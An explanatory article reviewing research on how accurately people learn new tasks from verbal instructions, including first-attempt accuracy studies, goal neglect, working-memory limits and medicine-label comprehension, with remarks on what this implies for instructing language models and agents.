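# Learning new tasks from verbal instructions: how well people do it, and what that suggests for teaching AI systems

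## What does it mean to learn a task from an explanation?

People learn many new tasks from a spoken or written explanation, often without a trial run. Psychologists call this rapid instructed task learning, or RITL (pronounced "rittle"). Cole, Laurent and Stocco (2012) proposed the term in *Rapid instructed task learning* and defined it as the process of rapidly learning a novel rule or task from instructions, "typically, on the first trial". Their everyday examples are using a new smartphone, cooking a new kind of lasagna and playing checkers for the first time. Experimental psychology also depends on this ability, since nearly every study of human cognition begins with researchers telling participants what to do, but for a long time researchers used it much more than they studied it.

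### Tasks and ways of teaching them

*Nonverbal Task Learning* (Kunda, 2019) defines a task as a set of problems that share a format and a goal. The format determines which inputs are valid and how the learner may respond, and the goal determines which responses count as solutions. In tic-tac-toe, the input is a three-by-three grid, an opponent and an assigned mark. The learner may write one mark in an empty square on each turn, and the goal is to complete a line of their own marks before the opponent does. Someone who has learned the task can apply the format and goal to positions they have never seen.

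One way to learn a task is by trial and error, which means acting and then adjusting to feedback or reward. Computer scientists study this as reinforcement learning. A learner can pick up the wrong task this way. Kunda once watched an orangutan at Zoo Atlanta work at a touch screen, where he had to pick out the image that matched one he had just seen. He touched the correct image, in the top right of the screen, and got food. On the next trial he touched the top right again and was wrong. The screen then repeated that trial without two of the wrong images, which left the top right corner black, and he jabbed at the black corner several times. The rewarded trial fit "touch the matching picture" and "touch this spot" equally well, and he had no particular reason to prefer the first.

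A demonstration shows the task, or worked examples of it, without stating the rule. Kunda gives the example of a problem whose solution is a dot in the middle of a blue square. If the next problem had a blue circle, most people would probably put a dot in the middle of that too. If it had several blue shapes and an orange one, they might well disagree about whether the orange one should get a dot, because the demonstration doesn't show whether the rule depends on color.

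An instruction states what to do. It can use pictures alone, as the leaflets that come with IKEA furniture do, but Cole and colleagues argue that language is the most powerful form because it can specify an abstract task directly, as in "lift the red items". A learner who instead watches someone lift a red dotted hat, a red dotted shirt and a red striped shoe may still think the task concerns clothes until the person lifts a red striped ball.

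Everyday explanations also contain statements that don't tell the learner what to do. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, use the example of a novice mushroom forager to distinguish these descriptions from instructions. An instruction names an action, such as picking a particular mushroom. A description says what is good or bad, such as that green mushrooms tend to be tasty, and leaves the learner to work out the action. In their simulation, a speaker sent one message to a learner, who then made between one and ten choices. Instructions led to higher rewards when the learner had only one choice to make, but descriptions did better as the number of choices grew, because they still applied to patches of mushrooms that the speaker could not foresee.

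### Learning as a search among possible tasks

Cole and colleagues describe learning a task as a search through the possible tasks. Suppose the learner could see any of four shapes and respond with any of four gestures, which makes 16 possible pairings. One pairing is the task, and the learner does not know which.

A learner working by trial and error tries pairings of a stimulus and a response until one brings a reward. If the learner never repeats a failed pairing, this takes 8.5 attempts on average and 16 at most. A teacher can reduce the number by also rewarding attempts that come closer to the right one, which psychologists call shaping. In an example from Cole and colleagues, the learner then finds the right pairing on the sixth attempt. The teacher can also just say "Point left when you see a hollow diamond", and the learner needs only one attempt.

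The gap is so wide because a sentence can carry far more information than a failed attempt. Picking one option out of 16 takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, where each bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the options, from 16 to 8, then to 4, 2 and 1. Eight words of English can easily carry four bits. A first failed attempt rules out one pairing and leaves 15, which provides only log₂(16/15), or about 0.09 bits. The gap also grows with the number of options. Doubling the list to 32 adds one bit to what the sentence has to convey, but adds 16 attempts to the worst case of trial and error.

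However, four bits are enough only for a listener who already knows the options. The listener must know what a hollow diamond looks like and what pointing left involves, and must understand the sentence as a rule for the coming trials. The orangutan lacked this kind of knowledge, since he apparently treated every point on the screen as a possible answer. A teacher whose pupil doesn't know the options must convey them too, which makes the explanation much longer. So the search picture explains the speed of instruction partly by assuming a good deal of prior learning. It also equates knowing which task is meant with being able to do it. Cole and colleagues concede that this fails for a professional-level tennis backhand, which is so nuanced that it is difficult or impossible to specify directly.

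The mathematician Alan Turing had made much the same argument about machines decades earlier. If a teacher can use only rewards and punishments, Turing (1950) reasoned, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed, roughly, the number of rewards and punishments given, so picking out one of 16 options would take at least four. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no". His remedy was to use rewards and punishments to teach a machine to obey orders in some language, and then to teach it the rest through orders. The language, he wrote, "will diminish greatly the number of punishments and rewards required".

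Attempts can also be dangerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of how machine-learning systems can cause accidents, gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers. They can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and they need very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

### Why the first attempt matters

To measure how well people learn a task from an explanation alone, researchers use first-attempt accuracy, the share of correct responses the first time a person performs a new task, before any feedback. From the second attempt on, the learner has experience of the task as well as the instruction. Cole and colleagues report that people's behaviour shifts sharply between their first and second encounters with a new task, even when they do other tasks in between.

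This creates a practical difficulty, because each person has only one first attempt at any task. Experimenters get around it by building many small tasks and pooling the first attempts. One common method combines component rules, which are simple operations that people already know. In one experiment, Cole and other colleagues combined 12 such rules into 64 tasks. In one of these, participants read two words, such as "grape" and "apple", and pressed a button with the left index finger if both things were sweet or neither was. *Cognitive Control*, a 2024 review, describes the general design as a matrix of stimuli, rules and responses in which every combination makes a new task. In two experiments, people got about 90% correct on the first trial, a level that macaque monkeys took 20 trials to reach on simple rules linking a picture to an eye movement. But only the combination is new to participants.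 They already know what "sweet" means and which finger is which, so a high score shows that they can combine familiar pieces as soon as they are told to, a narrower ability than learning something wholly unfamiliar.

### A common claim and its four parts

A widespread view combines four claims: people learn a new task from an explanation, they make few mistakes, they know when the task is beyond them, and AI systems with enough general ability can learn in the same way. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

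One claim is that people make few mistakes after an explanation. *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing*, a 2013 paper on computational models of the brain, describes instructed learning as tending to be "fast, proactive, and error-free". In *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials*, Ruge, Schäfer and colleagues (2019) write that people "instantaneously get the hang of tasks they have never performed before", giving the example rule "for coffee, press red button". *Instructing somebody else to act*, from 2024, illustrates the same ability with a driving lesson, in which the learner hears "turn left" and must make the turn within seconds. But a learner can obey "activate the blinker" straight away and still be months from driving well, so the claim may be true of short instructions without being true of the whole skill.

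Whether someone counts as having learned a task also depends on the scoring. *Learning from Task Descriptions* (Weller, Lourie and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that people can solve new tasks by reading instructions, and introduces a test in which each task is a question, such as whether a visitor can hike to a waterfall at a given national park. The reader has to answer the question for about twenty passages, and the task counts as solved only if performance across all of them reaches a fixed threshold. The paper estimates human performance at 42% on this measure. Someone can answer correctly for most of the passages and still miss the threshold, so the figure doesn't mean that people got most answers wrong. But a person who makes "few mistakes" may not have mastered the task by this stricter standard.

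How well people perform a task is a separate question from whether they notice when they lack competence. A person might rarely make mistakes but not know when they do, or make them often and know every time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes the same distinction for machines in unfamiliar conditions, asking both that a system often perform well and that it know when it is performing badly. The paper also remarks that recognising one's own ignorance is a "key (and often rare) skill" for people in situations their experience has not prepared them for. This is a passing comment by AI researchers, not a measurement, but it goes against the popular assumption that people notice when they lack competence.

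On this view, general reasoning and world knowledge (what a learner already knows about objects, people and conventions) also explain both the accuracy and the self-awareness. Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers*, agrees that people combine world knowledge with the content of an instruction to plan a new task, but proposes that they also have an evolved bias towards following instructions. The 16 pairings show that some knowledge is necessary. It is harder to establish whether general knowledge and reasoning are sufficient. If they are, any system with enough of both should learn from explanations. But if people also rely on something more specific, a system could reason well and know a great deal, yet still follow new rules badly.

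The last statement, that people can therefore teach AI systems as they teach each other, is the practical one. Weller and colleagues set this as a goal in 2020. They pointed out that the workers who labelled training data for language software learned the task from a written description, but researchers at the time then discarded the description and left the software to recover the task from thousands of labelled examples. They proposed giving the software the description instead, and the best system they tried scored 12% on their test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, drew a similar contrast between people, who can generally perform a new language task from a few examples or simple instructions, and the systems of the day.

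This was once a research goal and is now ordinary advice. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to writing instructions for its Claude models, recommends thinking of Claude as a brilliant new employee who does not know the organisation's norms. It also suggests showing the instructions to a colleague who has little context, and says that if the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. This test is a sensible way to catch unclear instructions, but it does not support the much stronger claim that whatever is clear enough for a colleague is clear enough for a model.

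### Where an explanation enters a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. It contains a neural network, a large set of simple, connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights, which together store what the model has learned.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, which gives it a broad range of information. The result is called a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the model further, usually on a smaller and more specific body of data, and changes its weights again. In one kind of fine-tuning, called instruction tuning, developers train the model on many pairs of an instruction and a suitable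 response, across tasks such as translation and arithmetic, until it carries out new instructions. Many developers also apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs based on human preferences or automatic checks. Turing similarly planned to train the machine to follow orders first, and then to use orders to teach it particular things.

A user's explanation normally comes after training and ordinarily leaves the model's weights unchanged. It goes into the model's context, which is the text available to the model when it does a task, including the user's request, any accompanying documents, and the conversation so far. A model that applies a rule stated in its context but absent from its training is doing context learning. A context that states the rule resembles an instruction to a person, while one that contains only worked examples resembles a demonstration. A person who has understood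 a rule may well remember it the next day, but a model with fixed weights will have it then only if a person or a piece of software puts it back into the context.

An AI agent is a model with software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. Agents have made longer explanations useful, since a procedure of many steps doesn't much help a program that only answers a single question. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced folders of instructions, scripts and other resources that an agent can load when it needs them. The written procedure in each folder is called a skill file, and the company compared building one to writing "an onboarding guide for a new hire".

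## How accurate are people on a new task right after instruction?

The evidence that people get about 90% correct on their first try at a short new rule comes mostly from two experimental designs that researchers introduced around 2010. One uses new stimuli, and the other uses new combinations of rules.

### Two ways to make a task new

Ruge and Wolfensteller (2010), in *Rapid formation of pragmatic rule representations in the human brain*, used shapes that participants had never seen and a few simple, familiar responses. An instruction might pair a star-like shape and a spiral with the left hand, and two other odd shapes with the right. Participants then responded to the shapes as they appeared. After a short run of trials, the experimenters introduced new shapes with new pairings so that they could observe another first attempt.

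Ruge and colleagues used the same design in their 2019 experiments, with nouns in place of shapes. While participants read each noun, vertical bars around it showed which response to give. The bars then disappeared, and four of the nouns came up four times each in random order. In the harder blocks, participants studied ten nouns without knowing which four would appear. They made more mistakes after studying ten nouns than after studying four. In both cases accuracy rose over the four repetitions, although participants saw no score until the end of the block. In some blocks of a second experiment, the bars appeared only later, next to each noun as people responded, so there was nothing to memorise. People were more accurate in those blocks, so some of the early mistakes in the other blocks probably came from forgetting which response went with a noun.

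The second design combines 12 component rules into 64 tasks. Four of the rules concern a property of an object (sweet, loud, soft, green), four specify how to combine the answers for two words (for example, "same" or "just one"), and four specify a finger. Each task takes one rule of each kind. In Cole (2009), *The Biological Basis of Rapid Instructed Task Learning*, participants first spent two hours practising four of the tasks, with 90 trials on each. Cole chose the four so that each rule appeared in exactly one of them.

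One to seven days later, the participants did those four tasks in a brain scanner, mixed with the 60 they had never seen. The three rules of a task appeared one after another, for about a second each. After a pause of two to six seconds, two words appeared. The participant pressed with the named finger if the rule held and with the other finger on the same hand if it did not. Two more pairs of words followed, and novel tasks were not repeated after that.

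On the first pair of words, the 15 participants were right 92.2% of the time on novel tasks and 94.3% of the time on practised ones. The two-point gap is a better measure of how much novelty reduced accuracy than either score, because both kinds of task used the same rules and words. Some wrong answers were probably not failures to learn the task. Cole counted a word as green, for instance, if more than 75% of a separate group of raters called it green, so a participant could follow the rule but be marked wrong for disagreeing with the raters about a word.

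*Rapid transfer of abstract rules to novel contexts* (Cole, Etzel and colleagues, 2011) reports almost the same scores, 92% on novel tasks and 93% on practised ones. But the paper reanalyses data from the 2010 experiment, and the dissertation describes the same procedure with one more participant. So these scores are best treated as a single result from about 15 young adults.

### A larger test

*It's Hard to Prepare for Task Novelty* (Chai, Palenciano and colleagues, 2025) provides much more data, from four online experiments with 222 people in the final analysis. The experiments tested whether people can prepare for novelty itself. In half of the blocks, a cue told participants whether the next task would be novel or practised, but not what it was. In the other half, they saw only a row of X's. The cue had no effect on speed or accuracy in the combined results. In the third experiment,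 it seemed to help people switch from a practised task to a novel one, but this benefit disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. Apparently people need to know at least part of the task before they can usefully prepare for it.

For the first two experiments, the researchers simplified the 64-task design by dropping the finger rules and combining six logical rules with six properties to make 36 tasks. Participants answered "true" or "false" with one of two keys. The last two experiments returned to 64 tasks, and participants pressed a key with the named finger if the rule held and the space bar if it did not. Participants received no feedback during the test.

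| Experiment (people analysed) | Tasks | Time to read the instruction | Practice trials on each practised task | Appearances of each novel task | Correct, novel | Correct, practised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (51) | 36 | Self-paced | 70 | 4 | 87% | 88% |
| 2 (47) | 36 | 1 second | 70 | 4 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 (56) | 64 | 1 second | 120 | 2 | 87–88% | 88% |
| 4 (68) | 64 | 1 second | 120 | 2 | 90% | 91% |

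The accuracy gap was statistically significant in the second and fourth experiments, but not in the other two. But people responded more slowly on novel tasks in all four experiments, by about 58, 57, 24 and 18 milliseconds. In the first experiment, they also took slightly longer to read a novel instruction before pressing a key to continue (1,180 milliseconds compared with 1,137).

### Does more time to prepare help?

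Chai and colleagues compare their first two experiments and conclude that people can be as accurate on a novel task as on a practised one if they have enough time to prepare. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate preparation time. People who set their own pace in the first experiment spent only about 1.2 seconds on a novel instruction, barely longer than the fixed one second in the next experiment. They may have benefited from being able to spend longer on the few instructions they found hard. The meaning of each key also varied from trial to trial in the first experiment but stayed fixed in the second. In the third and fourth experiments, people again had only one second, yet novelty lowered their accuracy by at most one percentage point. They had practised each component rule 120 times instead of 70, which may have made up for the short reading time. But they were also paid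 adults rather than first-year psychology students, so practice may not be the whole explanation.

*A role for proactive control in rapid instructed task learning* (Cole, Patrick and colleagues, 2018) reports a more direct comparison, between 60 novel tasks and four practised ones. Participants either had a fixed time to prepare or started when they were ready. With a fixed time, they were less accurate on the novel tasks. When they set their own pace, they took longer over the novel tasks and were about as accurate on them as on the practised ones. Each participant also tended to be more accurate on the novel tasks they had prepared for longest. The researchers found no such trial-to-trial link on practised tasks.

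People speed up over a session, which can hide or distort the effect of preparation time on accuracy. Reimer, Chen and Verbruggen (2021), in *Benefits and costs of self-paced preparation of novel task instructions*, dealt with this by comparing only neighbouring blocks. They reanalysed an experiment with about 200 people aged 4 to 19, who learned two pairings at a time, such as "lion, left key" and "clown, right key". Across these pairs of blocks, participants got 88% of their first attempts right in the block with longer preparation (about 4.1 seconds on average) and 83% in the block with shorter preparation (about 2.8 seconds). The difference was reliable only from the age of eight. Longer preparation did not make responses faster. Reimer and colleagues then found the same benefit in a new experiment with adults, who learned four pairings and had a single trial on each set.

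In all of these self-paced results, participants chose how long to prepare. A lapse of attention could both shorten preparation and cause a mistake, in which case making people wait another second would help little. *Deconstructing Proactive Control and Reward Incentive Effects on Rapid Instructed Task Learning*, a later set of three experiments, gives this explanation some support. It replicates the link between longer preparation and higher accuracy on novel tasks, but when offered more money for good performance, participants prepared for longer without becoming more accurate overall.

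### What the scores leave out

A score of 87% sounds higher than it is when there are only two keys to choose from, since someone who understood nothing would still be right about half the time. The usual correction assumes that a person either knows the answer or guesses at random. If *k* is the share of trials on which they know the answer, they guess on the remaining 1 − *k* and get half of those right:

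*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.87

*k* = (2 × 0.87) − 1 = 0.74

The correction for guessing implies that people in the first of the four online experiments knew the answer on about 74% of the novel trials. It also doubles the gap between novel and practised tasks. In the second experiment, the score falls from 84% to 68% on novel tasks and from 87% to 74% on practised ones. Cole's first-attempt score of 92.2% falls to 84.4%, assuming that participants who are unsure still remember which hand to use.

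This correction for guessing rests on a crude assumption. If someone knows the answer but accidentally presses the wrong key, the corrected figure will be too low. Partial understanding makes it too high. For example, someone who looks only at the first word on a "both sweet" trial will do better than chance, because if that word isn't sweet, the answer must be no. The corrected figure is still better than the raw one for comparison with scores from open-ended tasks, where guessing rarely works.

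Removing weak performers also raised the averages. Chai and colleagues recruited 258 people and excluded 36, some for scoring below 70% in practice or below 55% in the test, and others for unusual speeds or error rates. These exclusions can't account for most of the result. The first experiment excluded nine of its 60 participants, and if all nine had scored 50% on the novel tasks, including them would have lowered the average from 87% to about 81%. The researchers also dropped every trial that came straight after a mistake, when people may still have been flustered or confused. The effect of that is harder to estimate.

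Each novel task came up two or four times in these online experiments, so the scores don't measure only first attempts. Repetition probably made little difference, because participants got no feedback. In Cole's dissertation, accuracy on novel tasks was also nearly the same on the first pair of words (92.2%) as over all three pairs (92.0%).

A much more serious qualification is that participants in all these experiments with combined rules had already practised the component rules, using "sweet" or "both" dozens of times before meeting it in a new combination. To find out how much this practice mattered, Cole and colleagues (2011) looked at a separate group of 28 people, who did the same tasks with less time to prepare and respond. When these people first tried the tasks they were about to practise, most of the component rules were new to them too, and they got only 58% right, not much better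 than choosing between two fingers at random. After practice, they got 71% of their first attempts at novel combinations right.

The 58% is a rough estimate because it comes from the opening trials of only a few tasks per person, and the improvement to 71% only narrowly reached statistical significance. The estimate excludes the first task each person learned, so it doesn't just reflect confusion about how the experiment worked. Time pressure clearly lowered accuracy too, since the scanner group reached 92% on novel tasks without it. The scanner group's accuracy before practice is unknown because a technical fault lost the data. A score of around 90% therefore applies to people who have already rehearsed the parts of a task and have a few seconds to put them together. Ruge and Wolfensteller's participants did about as well on pairings they had never practised, but they only had to remember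 which hand went with which shape.

### Comparisons with other primates

The macaque monkeys that took 20 trials to match people's first-trial score had to learn which eye movement went with each of two pictures. Cole and colleagues explain in their review that the monkeys could do this quickly only if the pictures were new each time, whereas people in the 64-task experiment saw the same words repeatedly under different rules. The monkeys also needed months of training on the general format, including the timing of a trial and the kinds of pictures to expect. Cole and colleagues put the equivalent training for people at seconds to minutes, which seems low given the two-hour practice session.

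But this comparison is mostly between two ways of teaching, because the experimenters told the people the answer while the monkeys had to discover it from feedback. With two possible eye movements, even a perfect learner relying on feedback would get only half of its first attempts right. The result shows how much time an explanation saves a species that can use one, but not how fast monkeys can learn. They can be very quick in the right circumstances. *A One-Shot Shift from Explore to Exploit in Monkey Prefrontal Cortex* (2022) points out that animals sometimes learn in a single trial when they already know the structure of the problem and only have to fit a new item into it. A fairer test would teach the same species both ways. *Initial learning in the brain*, a 2024 brain-imaging study, does this with people and reports an advantage for instruction over trial and error.

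Kanzi, a bonobo who understood dozens of English words, is a closer match because he did learn from instructions. Researchers spoke simple requests to him, such as "Put your ball on the pine needles" or "Knife the sweet potatoes", and he often carried them out the first time he was asked. Cole and colleagues give his accuracy as 74% in their text and 70% in a caption, and compare it to that of a two-and-a-half-year-old child.

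Either figure for Kanzi is more impressive than it looks next to the human scores, because he could choose among many objects and actions and would seldom have been right by luck. His score needs almost no correction for guessing, while the students' 87% falls to 74% after correction. The match between that corrected figure and Kanzi's score is a coincidence, and it doesn't mean that Kanzi did as well as the students. Each of his requests named one concrete action with objects he could see. The students had to judge two words, combine the judgements under a logical rule and press the corresponding key, all within a few seconds. Kanzi's results do show that a non-human animal can act on a new spoken request without first practising that task.

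### Responses that start before any practice

A new instruction can affect people's responses before they start using it. The experiment with the lion and the clown included a phase designed to show this. Participants read that the lion meant the left key and the clown the right. Before using this rule, they had to press one fixed key, say the left, whenever any picture appeared, just to move on. Reimer and colleagues explain that people were slower to press left for the clown than for the lion, even though the identity of the picture was irrelevant. The instruction had linked the clown to the right key, and this link interfered with the left-key response.

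The same interference appeared in every age group and was largest in the youngest children, aged four and five. Palenciano, González-García and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Link between Novel Task Proceduralization and Motor Simulation*, describe the general process as quickly converting the instruction into a form ready for action. This readiness probably helps people respond correctly on the first attempt, since they have done part of the work before the first picture arrives.

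A response prepared from instructions can also start at the wrong moment. Cole, Braver and Meiran (2017), in *The task novelty paradox*, call this a "prepared reflex", in which people can take on a new goal at once, but the plan they form may then become active in the wrong situation. For example, someone who has just read that a red light on a machine means "press stop" may reach for the button during a demonstration they are only supposed to watch.

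The picture experiment tested only pairings of one picture with one key. A rule such as "if both words are sweet, press the left index finger" cannot pair one word with one finger, because the right response to "grape" depends on the other word. In Chai and colleagues' experiments, people were still slower on novel combinations of this kind than on practised ones, even after more than a second to prepare.

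## When do people make mistakes with instructions they have understood?

Someone who gets each step of a procedure right nine times out of ten will usually make at least one mistake if the procedure is long. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and success on one step doesn't change the odds on the others, the whole procedure succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten steps at *p* = 0.9:

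0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A person who is as accurate on each step as people are on short laboratory rules would complete a ten-step task without a mistake only about 35% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, they would need to be about 99% accurate on each step. At that accuracy, they would complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

Steps are rarely independent, though, partly because people differ. Suppose that half of a group get each step right 99% of the time and the other half 81% of the time. The average is still 90%, but the more accurate half complete ten steps without a mistake 90% of the time and the others 12%, so the group as a whole succeeds 51% of the time rather than the 35% the formula gives. When some people make more mistakes than others, the formula underestimates how often the group succeeds and greatly overestimates how often its less accurate members do.

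The formula also keeps *p* fixed, however long the instructions are. If each extra rule makes the others harder to follow, accuracy falls faster than the formula predicts. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants do this calculation more carefully. They start with tables of estimated error rates for single actions, then adjust for dependence between steps and the chance that someone notices a mistake.

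### Holding more rules in mind

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep active while using it. Pereg and Meiran (2019), in *Rapid instructed task learning (but not automatic effects of instructions) is influenced...*, tested what happens when a new task fills more of it. Students learned two or four new pairings between a picture or symbol and a key. They studied the pairings for as long as they liked, with a minimum of three seconds, and then responded to two of the pictures or symbols.

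The students took an average of 738 milliseconds to respond with four pairings, compared with 474 with two. This effect was very large, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside) of 0.86. The error rate rose only slightly, from 9.9% to 11.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The students had protected their accuracy by studying for longer, about 19 seconds instead of six.

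In a later experiment, Pereg and Meiran compared error rates with two pairings and with six. Errors on the first attempt rose from 7.1% to 11.6% when the four extra pairings were new and arbitrary, but stayed at about 8.5% when the extra pairings were easy to work out from the symbols. This fits the idea that new rules compete for working memory while familiar ones do not, but the difference between the two groups was too uncertain to confirm it.

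Small changes like this matter more over a whole procedure. If someone used each of the six pairings once and made mistakes independently at the original 7.1% rate, they would get all six right 64% of the time. At the higher rate of 11.6%, they would get all six right 48% of the time.

### Blocking inner speech

People seem to hold new instructions in mind partly by talking to themselves. Van 't Wout and Jarrold (2022), in *Articulatory suppression during instruction encoding impedes performance in choice reaction time tasks*, tested this by occupying people's speech while they studied the instructions. The instructions were pictures of six objects in the same order as their matching keys, so people could have learned them without words. While studying, they either said "tick, tick, tick" in time with a metronome, tapped a foot to the same beat, or ignored the metronome. They then did the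 task without distraction.

The 48 people in the first experiment made errors on 14.0% of trials after saying "tick", 7.8% after tapping a foot and 5.8% after no distraction (partial eta squared for speaking compared with tapping was 0.18). Foot tapping is a useful comparison because it is also a second activity but leaves the voice free. Blocking inner speech did more harm when people had less time to study. In the second experiment, the gap between speaking and tapping was 10.7 percentage points after ten seconds of study and 3.7 points after a minute. The error rates are averages over 36 trials with feedback after each mistake, not first-attempt scores, and the researchers replaced the few participants with extremely high error rates.

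Inner speech also helps for a short while after the instructions have gone. In *How does language support the acquisition of novel cognitive tasks?* (2022), van ’t Wout and Jarrold let people study the instructions without interference and blocked their inner speech only during the task. With six pairings, blocking it raised errors by 4.3 percentage points over the first two appearances of each picture, but the effect then disappeared. With four pairings, there was no reliable effect. People may therefore need little rehearsal for a short rule but depend on it when they first apply a longer one.

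### Knowing a rule and not following it

People sometimes fail to act on an instruction that they have understood and can still repeat, which the psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues call goal neglect. Neurologists had seen it in patients with major damage to the frontal lobes, and Duncan's group found it in healthy people too. *Binet's Error*, a review of theories of intelligence, describes one of Duncan's tasks, in which people watched pairs of letters and digits flash past, reported only the letters on one side, and switched sides when they saw a certain cue. The participants had shown beforehand that they understood and remembered these instructions, but they often failed to follow them.

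The clearest numbers come from *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012), which tested 88 adults aged 19 to 65 with IQs from 76 to 139. Each person learned two tasks, each with five rules for responding to displays of animals or coloured shapes, and spent 30 seconds reading each rule. The researchers then asked them how they would respond to each kind of display, corrected any wrong answers and repeated the questions until every answer was right. After 16 practice trials, each person did 40 more.

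Average accuracy was only 56%. Duncan and colleagues counted a rule as neglected if someone got less than 25% of its trials right, and people neglected 28% of the rules. In 65% of those cases, the person could still state the rule correctly when asked at the end. People therefore neglected about 18% of the rules (65% of 28%) despite remembering them.

The displays changed every 2.3 seconds, so some of these people may have been trying to follow the rule but responding too slowly. But time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Bhandari and Duncan still found neglect when they allowed up to 20 seconds for each response (*Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*, 2013). One of their rules was to touch the lower-case letter unless there was a dot below it, and in that case to touch the dot. The dot appeared on only a quarter of the trials. In 30 cases,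 someone got half or fewer of such exceptions right. In 11 of them, the most common mistake was to carry on as if the exception did not exist. Forgetting the rule could explain only nine of the 30.

### Why fluid intelligence matters

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems, which psychologists often measure with puzzles about shapes. In the experiment with 88 adults, it had a correlation of 0.57 with how accurately people followed the rules, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in fluid intelligence can therefore account statistically for about a third of the differences in accuracy (0.57 squared is 0.32). The correlation was just as strong when Duncan and colleagues left out every rule that people could not describe correctly at the end, so fluid intelligence seems to help people both remember rules and use them.

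Fluid intelligence correlated less strongly, between 0.35 and 0.45, with four better-known memory tests, such as repeating a string of digits. Duncan and colleagues propose that following new instructions and solving a reasoning puzzle both require people to build a mental programme that brings up the right rule at the right moment. This is plausible, but a correlation can't show that this is the ability the two tasks share.

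Bhandari and Duncan also found a correlation of 0.57 between fluid intelligence and accuracy on the exceptions in 32 people aged 40 to 67. People with IQs above 100 rarely scored below 50% on any part of a task, while some people with lower IQs failed almost completely on some parts. Many experiments on first attempts tested university students, who probably include few people with lower IQs. Their scores may therefore overstate how well the general population follows instructions.

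### Does every extra rule do harm?

Bhandari and Duncan describe a 2008 experiment in which people saw two digits on a screen, usually with a coloured shape around each. If the shapes matched in only colour or only shape, people had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise they had to do nothing. The experimenters also told one group to add the digits together if there were no shapes around them, but then said that no such digits would appear in the main part of the experiment.

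Both groups therefore did the same task, but the group that had learned the extra rule was much more likely to neglect the other rules. Many of them pressed a key when the shapes matched in both colour and shape, as if only one feature had matched. Duncan and colleagues concluded that neglect depends on the total number of rules in the instructions, even when people know they can ignore some of them.

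*Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, a brain-imaging study, similarly found that people missed more targets when they had four rules to choose from than when they had two, although only one rule applied at any moment.

Mistakes also depend on how the rules are grouped, not only on how many there are. Bhandari and Duncan gave people tasks in two separate parts, such as one about vehicles and one about books. They made some parts harder by adding rules about which picture to look at before responding. Extra rules in the vehicle part made people worse at applying the exceptions in that part (partial eta squared 0.29), but had no detectable effect on the exceptions in the book part (less than 0.01). The effect was nearly the same on easier trials where the extra rules did not apply, so it came more from what people had been told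 than from how much they had to do at that moment.

The two results may be compatible. The unused rule in the 2008 study applied to the same digits as the other rules, so people may have had trouble keeping them separate. If so, twenty rules in four separate parts should be easier to follow than twenty rules that all affect the same decision. The formula for ten steps would then work better for a recipe, where people finish one step before starting the next, than for a tax form full of exceptions to exceptions.

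### Written instructions in everyday life

Medicine labels are a test of whether people can follow short written instructions that matter to them. Davis, Wolf and colleagues showed eight common warning labels to 251 patients at a public hospital clinic in Louisiana and asked what each one meant (*Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels*, 2006). They counted an answer as correct only if it covered every part of the message.

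| Warning label | Correct, reading level up to 6th grade | Correct, 7th–8th grade | Correct, 9th grade or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take with food | 78% | 86% | 86% |
| Swallow whole, do not chew or crush | 46% | 85% | 78% |
| Take with plenty of water | 37% | 73% | 66% |
| No alcohol while taking the medicine | 42% | 65% | 60% |
| For external use only | 8% | 64% | 78% |
| Avoid long exposure to sunlight, natural or artificial | 4% | 36% | 35% |
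| Refrigerate, shake well, discard after a date | 8% | 18% | 22% |
| No dairy, antacids or iron within an hour of the medicine | 0% | 6% | 14% |

The best readers got the five one-step labels right about 73% of the time. If each part of "refrigerate, shake well, discard" were as hard as an average one-step label, the formula would predict that 39% of them would get all three parts right, but only 22% did. Some may have understood the label but left out a part when they explained it. The longer labels also tended to use harder words, so their low scores don't show the effect of length alone. "For external use only" is short and uses simple words, but it doesn't tell patients what to do, which may be why so many of the weaker readers got it wrong.

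These patients had often not understood the instruction. Another study by Davis and colleagues from the same year comes closer to separating understanding from action. It tested 395 patients at three clinics on the dosage instructions for five medicines. According to California Healthline's *Patient Safety*, 46% misunderstood at least one of the five labels, as did 38% of the patients with adequate literacy. The 46% is closer to the laboratory results than it looks, because if mistakes were independent, patients with 88% accuracy on each label would misunderstand at least one of the five about 47% of the time (1 − 0.88⁵). The true average accuracy per label was probably somewhat lower, because mistakes tend to cluster in the same people.

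The researchers also asked patients to count out the tablets they would take in a day for one of the medicines, the cough remedy guaifenesin. According to MDedge's *literacy affects drug label reading*, 80% of patients with adequate literacy got this right, compared with 63% of those with marginal literacy and 35% with low literacy. Far more people could read the label than could count out the dose. Lin notes in a summary for doctors, *Tips from Other Journals*, that people who can read a label can't necessarily take the medicine properly. If a label says to take two tablets twice a day, for example, the reader still has to work out that this means four a day.

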